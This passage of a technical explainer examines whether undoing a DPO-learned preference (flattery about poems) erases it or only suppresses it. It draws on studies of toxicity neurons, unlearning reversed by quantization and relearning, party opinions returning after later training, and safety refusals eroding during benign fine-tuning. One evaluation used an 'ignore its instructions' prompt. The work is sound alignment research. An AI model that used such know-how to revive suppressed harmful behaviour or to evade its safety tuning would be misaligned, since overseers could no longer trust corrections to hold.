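A reversal can partly erase a preference and partly suppress it, as a toy model with two weights shows. Suppose the lean towards flattery is w₁f₁ + w₂f₂, where f₁ is 1 when the user shares a poem and f₂ is 1 when the request is worded like those in the reversal data. DPO on the original poem pairs, where f₂ is 0, raises w₁ from 0 to 10. The engineer then trains against flattery on reworded requests, where both features are 1. Each step lowers both weights equally, so the lean reaches zero at w₁ = 5 and w₂ = −5. The model is indifferent on the reworded requests but still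 has a lean of 5 on the original wording. Reversing the original pairs instead would have brought w₁ back to 0.

In a real model, the hypotheses make different predictions about three kinds of test.

| Test | If the preference is erased | If it is suppressed |
|---|---|---|
| Internal activations on a poem request | Resemble those of a model retrained without the pairs | Still carry a signal for flattery that later layers override |
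| Small changes to the weights | No special tendency to bring flattery back | May weaken the override and bring flattery back |
| Later training | Flattery returns no faster than in the retrained model | Flattery returns faster |

### How DPO made GPT-2 less toxic

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, looked inside GPT-2 medium, a model with 355 million parameters, before and after DPO. In such a model, a vector called the hidden state passes through the layers, and each layer adds something to it. Part of each layer consists of neurons, each with a key vector k and a value vector v. For a hidden state x, the neurons together add

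sum over neurons of g(x · k) v

The function g is close to zero for most negative inputs, so a neuron adds much of its value vector only when the hidden state matches its key. Lee and colleagues trained a classifier to detect toxic comments from the hidden state, then looked for neurons whose value vectors pointed in the same direction as the classifier's weight vector. Several of these neurons made insults and swear words more likely.

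They then ran DPO on pairs made of a harmless and a toxic continuation of the same Wikipedia sentence. Training converged after about 6,000 pairs. On 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, the average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208. But the weights barely changed, and all the parameters, including those of the toxic neurons, had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with their original values. Many tiny changes in earlier layers had shifted the hidden state away from the toxic neurons' keys, so these neurons fired less. Lee and colleagues describe the shift as an "offset" that bypasses the toxic regions without removing them.

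Multiplying the keys of just 7 of the model's roughly 98,000 neurons by 10 raised toxicity to 0.458, almost exactly the original level, and hardly changed perplexity. This is good evidence that the toxic neurons still worked, but weaker evidence about how DPO had suppressed them, because a tenfold boost to neurons that promote insults would probably make a model more toxic however DPO had worked.

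### A change spread over all the neurons

Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, dispute that part of the account. They used activation patching, which replaces some of a model's internal values with values from another run or model. In the original model, they set the activations of the 256 neurons most closely aligned with toxicity to their post-DPO averages. If DPO worked mainly by lowering those activations, toxicity should have fallen nearly as far as it did after DPO.

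| Model | Original toxicity | After DPO | 256 toxic neurons patched | Four neuron groups patched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 0.139 |
| Gemma 2, 2 billion parameters | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 0.260 |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 0.138 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 0.278 |

The toxic neurons explained only 2.5 to 24% of the reduction. The rest came from slight shifts across all the neurons. A little over half of the neurons pushed the hidden state away from toxicity, and the others pushed it towards toxicity. The last column shows the effect of patching only the neurons that pushed away from toxicity, which Yang and colleagues sort into four groups by the direction of their value vectors and the sign of their activations. Patching them matches or exceeds most of DPO's effect, which is not very surprising because the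 selection leaves out every neuron that worked against the reduction.

The two studies still agree that the ability to write toxic text survives DPO. Yang and colleagues call it "thinly masked" and argue that a small disruption anywhere in the model could bring it back, but their patching experiments don't test this. An offset spread over hundreds of thousands of neurons might instead survive damage to a few of them better than one that depends on a handful.

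### Would a second update cancel the first?

In the toxicity studies, the model learned the unwanted behaviour in pretraining and DPO suppressed it, whereas in the poem example the model learned much of the flattery from DPO. If DPO adds only a small offset, reversing it requires cancelling much less than removing something learned in pretraining. But neutralization or inversion may suppress rather than erase the tendency to flatter that the reference model already had.

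An approximation in *MetaSteer* (2026) supports the idea that training on a flipped pair cancels the old preference. For a choice between two next tokens, it treats DPO's effect as a shift of the final hidden state in one direction, so a flipped pair should push the state back along the same line. But the final state depends on every earlier layer, and many different weight changes can produce the same shift, so the state can return to where it was without the weights returning to their old values.

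An engineer who has kept the pre-DPO checkpoint can compare the weights directly. Let a be the change in the weights during DPO and b the change during the reversal. If a and b have equal length and the cosine between them is c, the reversed model's distance from the pre-DPO weights is

|a| · √(2 + 2c)

At c = −1, the reversal cancels DPO exactly and restores the pre-DPO weights. At c = −0.5, the reversed model is as far from those weights as the tuned model was, even if every margin has returned to zero. At c = 0, it is 41% further away than the tuned model was. Distance alone doesn't prove suppression, because many weight changes barely affect behaviour, and two retrainings with different data orders also end up some distance apart. Measuring the distance takes little compute, but nobody appears to have published it for reversed preference pairs.

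The toy model suggests that flipping the original pairs would reverse more of the DPO change, whereas using new prompts or replacement answers would add more new changes. An engineer may still want the new prompts, because they help the model become frank about poems in general.

### Subtracting the weight difference

The most literal way to undo training is to subtract the change it made to the weights. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, call this change a task vector, which is the fine-tuned weights minus the weights before fine-tuning. For a DPO-tuned model, the edited weights would be

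θ_new = θ_DPO − λ(θ_DPO − θ_ref)

Subtracting the full DPO weight change (λ = 1) restores the reference model. Nothing from DPO remains to resurface, but the effects of all the other pairs in that stage are gone too. The weight change is the sum of all the training steps. Most of those steps mixed poem pairs with other data, and each depended on the ones before it, so the total doesn't show which part came from the poems.

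Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on toxic comments, then subtracted the resulting weight change from the original model. This moved the model past its starting point, in the opposite direction from the fine-tuning.

| Model | Toxic outputs | Perplexity on ordinary text |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.8% | 16.4 |
| Fine-tuned on toxic comments | 57% | 16.6 |
| Original minus the toxic vector | 0.8% | 16.9 |
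| Fine-tuned on non-toxic comments | 1.8% | 17.2 |
| Gradient ascent on toxic comments | 0.0% | above 10¹⁰ |

Gradient ascent ruined the model, but subtracting the vector hardly affected its fluency. This is probably because the vector comes from ordinary training, which leaves the model intact, whereas each ascent step starts from a model that earlier steps have already damaged. The training data here are single texts, not preference pairs, and the vector again represents a whole dataset.

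An engineer could use the same idea to target the poem pairs by training a copy of the reference model on those pairs alone and subtracting the resulting vector from the full DPO model. This assumes that the effects of different pairs simply add up. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, warns that weight arithmetic relies on tasks occupying nearly separate directions and that interactions between weights can defeat linear predictions. The assumption clearly fails when pairs are redundant. In the earlier example with 200 flattery pairs and a shared margin of 3, retraining without 50 of them leaves a margin of 2.71. A copy trained on only those 50 could also reach a margin of 3, and subtracting its vector would then remove nearly the whole preference, far more than retraining without them does.

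### Rounding can bring forgotten text back

Developers often quantize a finished model, which means storing its weights with fewer bits to save memory. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that this can restore text a model seemed to have forgotten. With N bits, the gap between allowed values is the largest weight in a block divided by 2^(N−1). In their example, where the largest weight is 200, the gap is 25 with 4 bits and about 1.6 with 8 bits. If the weights are spread evenly between the allowed values, changing each weight by 1 alters about 4% of the rounded values at 4 bits and 64% at 8 bits. Unlearning updates are usually small, so the original and unlearned models can share many weights after 4-bit rounding.

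The table shows how closely models continued passages from the Harry Potter books word for word, with higher scores meaning a closer match.

| Model | Full precision | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 99.8 | 99.0 | 85.3 |
| Ascent with a retain loss | 0.0 | 0.8 | 17.9 |
| NPO with a retain loss | 0.4 | 0.9 | 66.0 |
| Retrained without the books | 14.3 | – | 13.6 |

Rounding did not make the retrained model, which served as the control, any better at reciting the books, so NPO's score of 66.0 came from something the unlearned model still contained. On average, methods with a retain term kept 21% of the unwanted knowledge at full precision and 83% after 4-bit rounding.

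As a remedy, Zhang and colleagues used a higher learning rate but updated only the parts of the model with the largest gradients. With NPO, the score stayed at 0 after 4-bit rounding. However, the model scored 46.1 at full precision on related knowledge it was supposed to keep, compared with 57.0 for ordinary NPO, and the method was very sensitive to its settings.

These results concern memorised text, and preferences may behave differently. Training on the books probably changed the weights more than unlearning did, so rounding the weights hid the smaller change and left the larger one. DPO and its reversal may change the weights by similar amounts, so rounding could obscure both. An engineer could test this by rounding the weights of the tuned, reversed and retrained models and comparing how strongly each model favours flattery.

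### Relearning and movement inside the model

Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, made models forget research abstracts and computer code, then briefly fine-tuned them on the same texts. They also measured how far each layer's average activation shifted in the plane of the two directions in which the original model's activations varied most. The table gives this shift, averaged over all layers, for Yi-6B after 100 successive rounds of gradient ascent. The original model's accuracy on the texts was 78.9%.

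| Learning rate | Accuracy after ascent | Accuracy after relearning | Shift after ascent | Shift after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 16.8% | 80.8% | 9.6 | 2.1 |
| 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 9.1% | 80.0% | 11.5 | 1.4 |
| 3 × 10⁻⁵ | about 0% | 2.1% | 133.2 | 104.6 |

Accuracy after ascent was poor in every row and did little to predict which models would recover, but the internal shift clearly distinguished the models that recovered from the one that did not. NPO at the middle learning rate lowered accuracy to 51.0%, and relearning brought it back to 82.7%. The model that failed to recover was broken, since its accuracy on texts it was supposed to keep had fallen from 65.5% to zero and reached only 1.8% after relearning.

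Xu and colleagues count forgetting as reversible when relearning restores the original accuracy. Since the relearning data included the forgotten texts, some of the recovery may be new learning. Training a model that had never seen the texts on the same data would show how much. In one seemingly irreversible case, a method that updates only influential weights lowered accuracy on the forgotten texts to 27.8%, and relearning raised it only to 31.5%. But the relearning data in that case were unrelated to the forgotten texts, which makes forgetting more likely to appear irreversible, and accuracy on the retained texts was still 12 points below its original level after relearning.

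### Testing for erasure by patching

A change in a model's internal states doesn't prove that it has lost knowledge, so Lee, Kim and Jo (2026), in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, test for the knowledge itself. They take the original model, which knows a fact, replace its hidden state at one layer with the state from a retrained model that never learned the fact, and measure how much the log-probability of the right answer falls. They then repeat this with the state from the unlearned model. At one layer in their example, the first replacement lowers the log-probability by 1.71 and the second by only 0.44, so the unlearned model has erased about a quarter of what the retrained model lacks at that layer. A weighted average of this fraction over layers gives a score from 0 (intact) to 1 (erased).

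Lee, Kim and Jo checked the score on TOFU with a Llama model of 1 billion parameters, using 30 models that had seen the facts and 30 that had not. A cutoff of 0.77 separated the groups best. When one model was chosen at random from each group, the score ranked the two correctly 97% of the time. Two internal measures that Xu and colleagues also use did much worse, at 65% for the similarity of activation patterns and 71% for the sensitivity of the loss to each weight. Lee, Kim and Jo did not test the average shift in the table above, so it can still serve as a warning sign, but only for predicting recovery.

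At their best settings, NPO scored 0.619 and SimNPO 0.739, both short of the boundary. AltPO, which trains the model to prefer newly written alternatives, reached 0.816. Another model was trained with DPO to prefer "I don't know" to the facts. Reading answers directly from its hidden states suggested that 80% of the knowledge was gone, while patching suggested 21%. The original model's later layers could still use a signal that the direct reading missed.

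For the poem pairs, one would patch hidden states from the retrained and reversed models into the flattering model and measure its lean towards flattery instead of the probability of a fact. Suppose the retrained model's state lowers the lean from 13 to 5, but the reversed model's state lowers it only to 11. The reversal would then have removed a quarter of the difference at that layer (2 out of 8), even if the reversed model's own answers lean no further towards flattery than the retrained model's. The published score covers short answers such as names and book titles, and Lee, Kim and Jo leave open whether it extends to longer text such as a comment on a poem.

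## Does a reversed preference return after further training?

Developers usually keep training a model after reversing one of its preferences. They teach it new tasks, update its knowledge and tune it on new feedback, and every round changes the weights that the reversal depends on. If the reversal only suppressed a preference for flattering comments on poems, later training could weaken that suppression, even when none of the new data mention poems.

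Suppose a company has made its model frank about poems and then trains it further. If the model starts flattering again, whether that counts as a return of the old preference depends on what the model learned from the later data.

| Later training data | Example | What renewed flattery would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | Arithmetic problems | The preference came back unprompted |
| Related, without favouring either answer | Feedback on essays, half flattering and half frank | The preference came back unprompted, if the model now flatters more than the data do |
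| Teaching the old preference again | New pairs that reward flattery | The model learned what the data taught |

Training on new pairs that reward flattery would teach almost any model to flatter, including one that had never done so. With such data, only the speed of learning is informative. If the reversed model needs far fewer pairs to start flattering than a model that never preferred flattery, some of the old preference probably survived.

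Unrelated training also moves margins by chance. If each of 1,000 steps changes the poem margin by 0.01 in a random direction, the total change is typically about 0.3. If every step raises it by 0.01, the total is 10. A single run that leaves the model slightly more flattering is weak evidence that the preference has returned, while several runs that all drift that way are much stronger evidence.

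Nobody appears to have tested whether reversed preferences return after later training on unrelated data. The closest experiment was on survey opinions and used models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and training sets of up to 2,500 examples.

### Teaching a model one party's answers

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, taught models the opinions of one social group and then tried to undo the result. (A different Liu team traced bad answers to a reward model's training comparisons.) The questions came from OpinionQA, a collection of multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center surveys of Americans. Liu, Xu and colleagues compared two groups at a time, divided by party, education or religion, and kept only questions on which the groups' most common answers fell on opposite sides of the scale.

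For party, this left 200 questions. They reworded 100 of them in 25 ways each, which gave 2,500 training examples. They kept the other 100 out of training to test whether a preference spread to new questions.

Each training set came in 11 versions, with the Democratic answer in 0 to 100% of examples, in steps of 10 points. The models were the base versions of Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters), Qwen3 (8 billion) and OLMo 2 (7 billion). Training always began with supervised fine-tuning. It then either stopped or continued with DPO, with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), or with both in either order. In GRPO, the model writes several answers to each prompt (eight in this case), and training makes the answers with above-average rewards more likely.

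The agreement score is the number of questions on which the model's top answer matches the Democratic majority, divided by the number on which it matches either party's majority. A score of 1 means all the matches are with Democrats, 0 means all are with Republicans, and 0.5 means they are split equally.

The models' preferences were more lopsided than their training data. When 60% of the training answers were Democratic, Llama scored 0.72 after supervised fine-tuning and 0.75 after DPO. This is partly because the score counts only top answers, so a model that gave the Democratic answer 60% probability on every question would score 1. But the effect persisted when Liu and colleagues compared full answer distributions. On questions absent from training, preferences shifted in the same direction but less far, and they levelled off once one group supplied about 70% of the answers.

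### How much opposing data a reversal needs

To test removal, Liu and colleagues trained 11 Llama models whose agreement scores ranged from 0.00 to 0.99, then trained each again on all 11 mixes. After a second round of supervised fine-tuning, every model's agreement score crossed 0.5 when the mix was 40 to 60% Democratic, regardless of its starting score. The same was true of Qwen3 and OLMo 2.

DPO preserved much more of the old preference, and GRPO preserved even more. The next table shows what share of the new data had to contain the opposing party's answers for the two most extreme starting models. "Neutral" means an agreement score between 0.4 and 0.6.

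| First preference | Second stage | Kept the preference | Became neutral | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Republican | Supervised | 0–40% | 50% | 60–100% |
| Republican | DPO | 0–60% | 70% | 80–100% |
| Republican | GRPO | 0–100% | – | – |
| Democratic | Supervised | 0–40% | 50% | 60–100% |
| Democratic | DPO | 0–60% | – | 70–100% |
| Democratic | GRPO | 0–70% | 80–100% | – |

The DPO rows test the formula for mixing original and flipped pairs fairly directly. Every DPO example contained both parties' answers, and only the label changed with the mix. The reference was a frozen copy of the model at the start of the DPO stage. With that reference, the formula correctly predicted that a balanced mix would change nothing, however strong the existing preference, and that reversing a stronger preference would take a larger share of flipped pairs.

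We can tell only that they held approximately, because agreement scores count questions and don't measure how strongly the model leans on each one. At β = 0.1, a share of 70% should cancel a lean of 8.5 nats. A stricter test would be to check whether the Republican model started near that value.

DPO's apparent tendency to keep the old preference therefore comes at least partly from the choice of reference. The formula predicts that with a neutral earlier model as the reference, training on a balanced mix would make the model neutral again, but Liu and colleagues did not try this.

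Supervised fine-tuning also used a higher learning rate, 2 × 10⁻⁴, which is 40 times the rate for DPO and GRPO. This probably helped it overwrite what the models had learned earlier, although DPO could also reverse the models at its lower rate when the opposing share was high enough.

GRPO probably failed on the Republican model for a simpler reason. It can reinforce only answers that the model writes. If all eight samples give the Republican answer when the reward is for the Democratic one, they all score zero and the update has no answer to reinforce. An engineer using GRPO to reduce flattery could face the same problem if the model never wrote a frank comment on its own.

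Combining DPO and GRPO made old preferences harder to remove. When GRPO came last, no mix restored equal agreement for 4 of the 11 starting Llama models, 5 of the Qwen3 models and 8 of the OLMo 2 models. When DPO came last, no mix restored it for 3 Llama models and 7 Qwen3 models, but some mix did for every OLMo 2 model, so the better order depends on the model.

A model can also score neutral overall either because it has little preference on each question or because its strong preferences cancel out. Liu and colleagues measured confidence on a scale from 0, where all options are equally likely, to 1, where the model is certain. After training on balanced data, confidence was below 0.25 with supervised fine-tuning alone and about 0.7 when DPO followed. The supervised models were close to indifferent on individual questions, while the DPO models strongly favoured one answer, which was Democratic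 about half the time and Republican the other half. Similarly, a model trained on the poem pairs would not be neutralized if it flattered half the poets and criticised the others.

### A return after balanced training

Some of the models trained in three stages were used to test the effect of related data that favours neither side. In the four runs below, all with Llama, DPO used only one party's answers, and GRPO then rewarded each party's answers half the time.

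| After supervised fine-tuning | After one-sided DPO | After balanced GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Democratic | Republican | Democratic |
| Neutral | Republican | Republican |
| Republican | Democratic | Neutral |
| Neutral | Democratic | Democratic |

Two of these models were Republican after DPO and then received the same balanced training. The one that started neutral stayed Republican, whereas the one that started Democratic became Democratic again. Balanced data would at most have made that model neutral, so they can't explain its return. The model that started Republican and became Democratic after DPO returned only partway, but the contrast with the model that started neutral was the same.

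This is the most direct evidence that a preference reversed by DPO can come back on its own, but it is thin, because each row is a single run and the outcomes for neighbouring mixes are erratic. The model in the first row also became Democratic with 60, 70 and 90% Democratic rewards, but it was neutral at 80% and stayed Republican at 100%. It also stayed Republican at 40% or less, so a balanced mix was close to the tipping point. Repeating the four runs with several random seeds would take little compute and show how reliable the pattern is.

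### Forty examples of the old opinion

Liu and colleagues also measured how easily further training could push a model towards the party it currently opposed. They fine-tuned 297 Llama models on 40 answers from that party, all to questions outside the test set, so that the models could not change their test answers by memorising them. The flip rate is the share of answers that switched from the model's current side to the other.

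The 40 examples teach a reversed model its old preference again, but they teach a model that ended with its first preference the opposite of what it learned first, so that model is a useful control.

| First preference → final preference | Two stages | Three stages |
|---|---|---|
| Republican → Democratic | 37% | 83% |
| Democratic → Republican | 35% | 62% |
| Republican → Republican | 20% | 25% |
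| Democratic → Democratic | 26% | 28% |
| Neutral → Democratic | 29% | 41% |
| Neutral → Republican | 36% | 44% |

In the three-stage models, further training undid reversed preferences two to three times as often as preferences that ended the same as they began, and more often than preferences acquired from a neutral start. In the two-stage models, the gap was much smaller, and reversed preferences were barely less stable than those acquired from a neutral start.

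The larger gap may come from the reversal method, or from its lower learning rate, rather than from the number of stages. A second round of supervised fine-tuning had reversed 10 of the 17 reversed two-stage models, and their flip rates were only 21% and 24%. DPO had reversed the other 7, with flip rates of 63% for those that were now Democratic and 48% for those that were now Republican. None of the three-stage models had been reversed by a second supervised round.

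Opinions that DPO taught last were easy to change even when the model had started out neutral, and an opposite first preference sometimes made them easier to change. Models that DPO had moved to Republican had about the same flip rate whether they started neutral (50%) or Democratic (48%). For models moved to Democratic, the starting point made a clear difference, with a flip rate of 35% from neutral and 63% from Republican.

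The other two models showed the same broad pattern. In Qwen3, 55% of answers flipped where later stages had changed a clear first preference, compared with 20% where they had kept it. In OLMo 2, the rates were 64% and 26%.

A developer who tested the reversed models only with persuasive prompts would have missed this and judged them very stable. When the prompt attributed the opposing answer to most people or to researchers, or simply mentioned it, at most 5% of the reversed Llama models' answers flipped on average. When the prompt told the model to ignore its instructions and output the opposing option's number, at most 6% flipped, compared with up to 58% for models that had started neutral.

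Liu and colleagues also halved the weight change from the last training stage. This flipped 59% and 48% of answers in the reversed two-stage models, 57% and 21% in the reversed three-stage models, and no more than 6% in any group that had kept its preference. The result is nearly guaranteed, because when the last stage has reversed a preference, halving its weight change moves the model halfway back to one that still held it. It doesn't show that ordinary training would move the weights in that direction.

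### What the models may have learned instead

Another check casts doubt on whether these models had learned opinions. When Liu and colleagues reversed the order of the answer options, the effect of the training mix usually reversed too, so a model trained on Democratic answers tended to look Republican. The models had apparently learned which number to give for each question more than which view to express. Three instruction-tuned models without the opinion training were also sensitive to option order, so the weakness is not specific to this experiment.

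The preference could therefore have returned quickly after 40 examples partly because the model went back to old habits of picking certain numbers. Preference pairs about poems contain whole comments, so a model has no option numbers to learn from them, and the preference might return at quite a different speed.

The mix of opinions hardly affected general ability, but the training itself lowered some scores. Without a reasoning step, Llama's GSM8K score fell from 49.7% to between 39.8 and 42.4%, depending on the training path, and its MMLU score fell from 66.8% to about 62%. Qwen3's GSM8K score did not fall, but its instruction-following score dropped from 36.2% to between 25 and 28%. The earlier stages in these checks used balanced data, so the figures don't measure how reversing a strong preference affects general ability.

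### Resistance and rebound

An earlier theory suggests why old behaviour might return. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Language Models Resist Alignment* that language models are elastic. In their account, a pretrained model tends to keep its original behaviour during tuning, which they call resistance. They use rebound to mean that a tuned model moves back towards that behaviour when later training pushes against the tuning, and does so faster the more tuning it has had.

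Ji and colleagues treat a model as a compression program. If a model gives a text the probability q, an ideal code can store the text in −log₂ q bits, so lowering the training loss is the same as compressing the training data better. A model of limited size can't compress everything perfectly and does best overall by favoring the largest dataset. They prove that when a small new dataset joins a large pretraining set and a much smaller tuning set, the fit to the tuning set worsens faster than the fit to the pretraining set, by a factor of roughly the ratio of the two sets' sizes. If pretraining used 1,000 times as much data as tuning, the fit to the tuning set worsens about 1,000 times as fast. They compare the datasets to springs joined end to end, where the weaker spring stretches further under the same force.

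The proof assumes that word sequences in each dataset follow a particular power law. More importantly, it describes a model that fits all three datasets at once, whereas real training uses them one after another. The theorem does not account for this order, although recent data often strongly influence a model's behaviour.

For the poem pairs, the theory predicts a return towards pretrained behaviour rather than towards the behaviour learned in DPO. In the running example, the lean towards flattery was +3 in the reference model, +13 after DPO and −6 after inversion. A complete rebound would bring it back to about +3, because the reference model is the closest stand-in for pretrained behaviour. The size argument doesn't favour the original pairs over the flipped ones either, because there are equally many of each. The theory therefore gives more reason to worry about inversion than about removal,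 since removal's target of +5 is already close to +3.

### The experiments behind the theory

To test resistance, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters and a Llama 3 model with 8 billion, saving a version of each model after each third of the training data. They then trained later versions on answers from earlier ones, and vice versa. Training a later version on an earlier version's answers gave the lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, across three datasets. For the smaller Llama 2 on general instructions, the loss was 0.167 when the last version was trained on the first version's answers and 0.235 in the opposite direction. Some gaps were tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721.

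These losses are hard to interpret because the two directions use different target texts. If later versions write more varied answers, those answers are harder for any model to predict, so the forward loss will be higher even without resistance.

The rebound experiments used Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B on two tasks, continuing film reviews positively and answering safely. Ji and colleagues first trained the models on 1,000 to 10,000 good examples and then on 100 to 2,000 bad ones. Models trained on more good examples performed better before the bad training, but they deteriorated faster during it and ended up worse. The decline was steep at first and then slowed.

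Among Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters, the larger ones deteriorated faster. TinyLlama versions with more pretraining, from 2 to 3 trillion tokens, also deteriorated faster. If this trend continued, reversals would be less durable in leading commercial models than in the small ones researchers usually test, but a range of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters is a weak basis for that forecast.

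All the rebound tests used examples of the unwanted behaviour, so they measure how fast it can be taught again, not whether it returns by itself. Their results also fit poorly with part of the opinion study, where clear first preferences that survived the later stages were harder to flip than preferences acquired from a neutral start, with flip rates of 20 to 28% against 29 to 44%. The models with surviving preferences had all begun with entirely one-sided data, which should have made them less stable if the rebound account were right. The comparison is loose, though, because some of these models later received balanced or opposing data. Each stage also used the same number of opinion examples, so dataset size can't explain why the first preference had so much influence.

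### Safety lost while learning unrelated tasks

Evidence from harmless data more directly supports a return. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) applied ordinary fine-tuning to models using 3,000 randomly chosen examples from Dolly, a set of harmless instructions and answers. The rate at which the models complied with harmful requests rose from 2.1% to 12.7% for Qwen2.5 (7 billion parameters) and from 3.2% to 9.8% for Llama 3.1 (8 billion).

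Bach and colleagues also trained models on four datasets in a row, covering general instructions, arithmetic, medical questions and reading comprehension. Compliance averaged 36.7% over the four stages for Qwen2.5, 44.2% for Llama 3.1 and 16.6% for a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters. They put the general instructions first partly to reduce excessive refusals, so they intended the models to refuse less often, but hardly to this extent.

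Tuning teaches a model to refuse harmful requests despite different tendencies from pretraining, much as an inversion would teach frankness to a reference model that already flattered. Refusal is not itself a reversed preference pair, but the results suggest that harmless later training can erode behaviour learned in this way.

Bach and colleagues compared training on examples with large gradients, which call for big changes to the model, with training on examples whose gradients were near the median. The large-gradient examples left the models closer to their pretrained versions and further from their safety-tuned ones, which fits the theory of rebound. For Llama 3.1, the divergence from the pretrained model was 0.51, compared with 0.68 after training on the median examples.

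Their test of the direction of these gradients gave weaker support. They looked only at the 1,000 parameters that safety tuning had changed most in selected parts of the model. In the last layer, large gradients pointed slightly more towards the pretrained weights than medium ones did. The cosines were 0.119 for large gradients and 0.104 for medium ones in one part of Qwen2.5, and 0.104 and 0.102 in one part of Llama 3.1. The correlations between gradient size and direction ranged from 0.18 to 0.41, and the middle layers showed no effect.

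Answer length is another possible explanation, and a more ordinary one. Many large-gradient examples had very short target answers, while the tuned models usually write at length. Learning to answer in a word or two may disturb refusals, which are normally longer, without any general pull towards pretraining. Later data that taught the model to be brief could disturb a frank comment on a poem in the same way.

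### Relearning after unlearning

Unlearning researchers usually test whether forgotten material returns by training the model on a small part of it and asking about the rest. If the model recovers facts that were not in the new data, it must have kept them in some form, since nobody can guess one invented author's birthplace from another's. Models recover such facts often enough that apparent forgetting alone is weak evidence of erasure. For instance, Xu and colleagues' models often recovered after brief training on the forgotten texts.

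This test works less well for preferences. A preference is a general pattern, not a list of separate facts, so a model that has never preferred flattery can learn to prefer it from 40 poem pairs and apply this to new poems. A model's preference for flattery in new poems therefore doesn't prove that the old preference survived.

An engineer can instead compare how much training each model needs to reach the same lean. Suppose the model retrained without the poem pairs needs 200 new pairs to reach a lean of +10 towards flattery, and the reversed model needs only 40. If both started from the same lean, the difference of 160 pairs suggests that the reversal left behind some of what the model learned from the poem pairs. Otherwise, the model that started closer to flattery will seem to relearn faster just because it had less far to go.

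### Choosing later training data by gradient

The best-measured protection changes the later training rather than the reversal. In each batch, the method of Bach and colleagues first drops examples whose loss is unusually high or low. It then trains on the remaining examples whose gradient sizes are closest to the median, which make up about a fifth of the batch. It needs no safety data. The table shows how often models complied with harmful requests during the four-dataset sequence.

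| Later training | Qwen2.5 | Llama 3.1 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 36.7% | 44.2% | 16.6% |
| Random selection of examples | 31.1% | 31.9% | 11.8% |
| KL penalty towards the tuned model | 33.5% | 43.6% | 17.8% |
| O-LoRA, which keeps each task's changes in separate directions | 16.5% | 23.3% | 6.8% |
| Medium gradients | 10.2% | 18.3% | 6.0% |
| Smallest gradients | 8.4% | 13.3% | 3.0% |

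Random selection also helped, so part of the benefit may come from training on fewer examples. Limiting the size of every gradient without dropping any examples reduced Qwen2.5's rate only to 31.2%, which suggests that the choice of examples matters too. The KL penalty did little, although it directly discourages drift. This is a reason for caution about methods such as TRACE, which rely on a KL penalty during the reversal itself.

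The selection required 51% more computation. Average performance on the new tasks was 1.8 points higher than with ordinary fine-tuning for Qwen2.5, 3.9 points higher for Qwen3 and about the same for Llama 3.1. Choosing the smallest gradients protected safety better than choosing medium ones but lowered average performance by 0.8 to 1.9 points. Results also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 17.3 points for Llama 3.1 with medium gradients.

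Gradient size doesn't indicate content. A flattering comment on an essay may have a small gradient because it suits the model's tendencies, so the method would keep it. Developers would still have to screen later data for flattery.

### Making the reversal less sensitive

Sharpness-aware training changes the reversal step instead. An ordinary update lowers the loss at the current weights. A sharpness-aware update first finds the weight change, up to a small distance ρ, that would raise the loss most, then lowers the loss at that point. The resulting weights are in a flatter region of the loss, where small later changes raise the loss less.

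For a flipped pair the effect is easy to work out. To a first approximation, the worst change raises the margin m by ρ|∇m|, where |∇m| is the length of the margin's gradient. The update therefore minimises

−log σ(−(m + ρ|∇m|))

It can do this by pushing the margin down or by making the margin less sensitive to the weights. Suppose two reversed models both have a margin of −1, and ρ is 0.1. In the first model |∇m| is 20, so the worst change raises the margin to +1 and the old preference returns. In the second |∇m| is 5, so the margin rises only to −0.5.

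Finding the worst change requires an extra gradient at every step, which roughly doubles the compute needed for the reversal. Researchers have used the idea to slow the relearning of unlearned knowledge, but there appear to be no results for preference pairs. Later training can also move the weights much further than ρ, where the guarantee no longer applies.

### Copying the behaviour into a fresh model

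Distillation trains a student model to imitate the answers of a teacher model. If the reversed model writes frank comments but its weights still hold a suppressed tendency to flatter, a student trained only on those comments has less opportunity to learn that tendency. Unlearning researchers have proposed distillation as a way to turn suppression into something closer to erasure.

However, the student has to start from some set of weights, and a copy of the tuned model would keep the old preference. The pre-DPO checkpoint avoids that but retains any flattery learned in pretraining, and a developer who has that checkpoint and the original data could retrain without the poem pairs instead. Starting from random weights removes everything, but the cost is closer to that of building a new model.

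The opinion study shows that a student can also pick up preferences that are never mentioned in its training data. Liu and colleagues had teachers with opposite opinions answer 5,000 questions from tests of common sense, general knowledge or arithmetic, and trained smaller students on the answers. The teachers' agreement scores differed by 63 points on average. The students' scores differed by 1.5 to 5.6 points on average, always in the same direction as the teachers'. The effect is small, but a poorly reversed teacher could pass on some of its old preference through answers about arithmetic. Developers should therefore be careful about training a reversed model on data written by its flattering predecessor.

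Students can also inherit weaknesses. One Qwen3 student's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 68.9% to 29.6% because its teachers were much worse at arithmetic than it was.

### Replaying the flipped pairs

A developer can also mix some of the flipped poem pairs into every later round of training. As with the replay of good pairs, the pre-DPO model is the better reference, because the flipped pairs then cause large updates only if the old preference starts to return.

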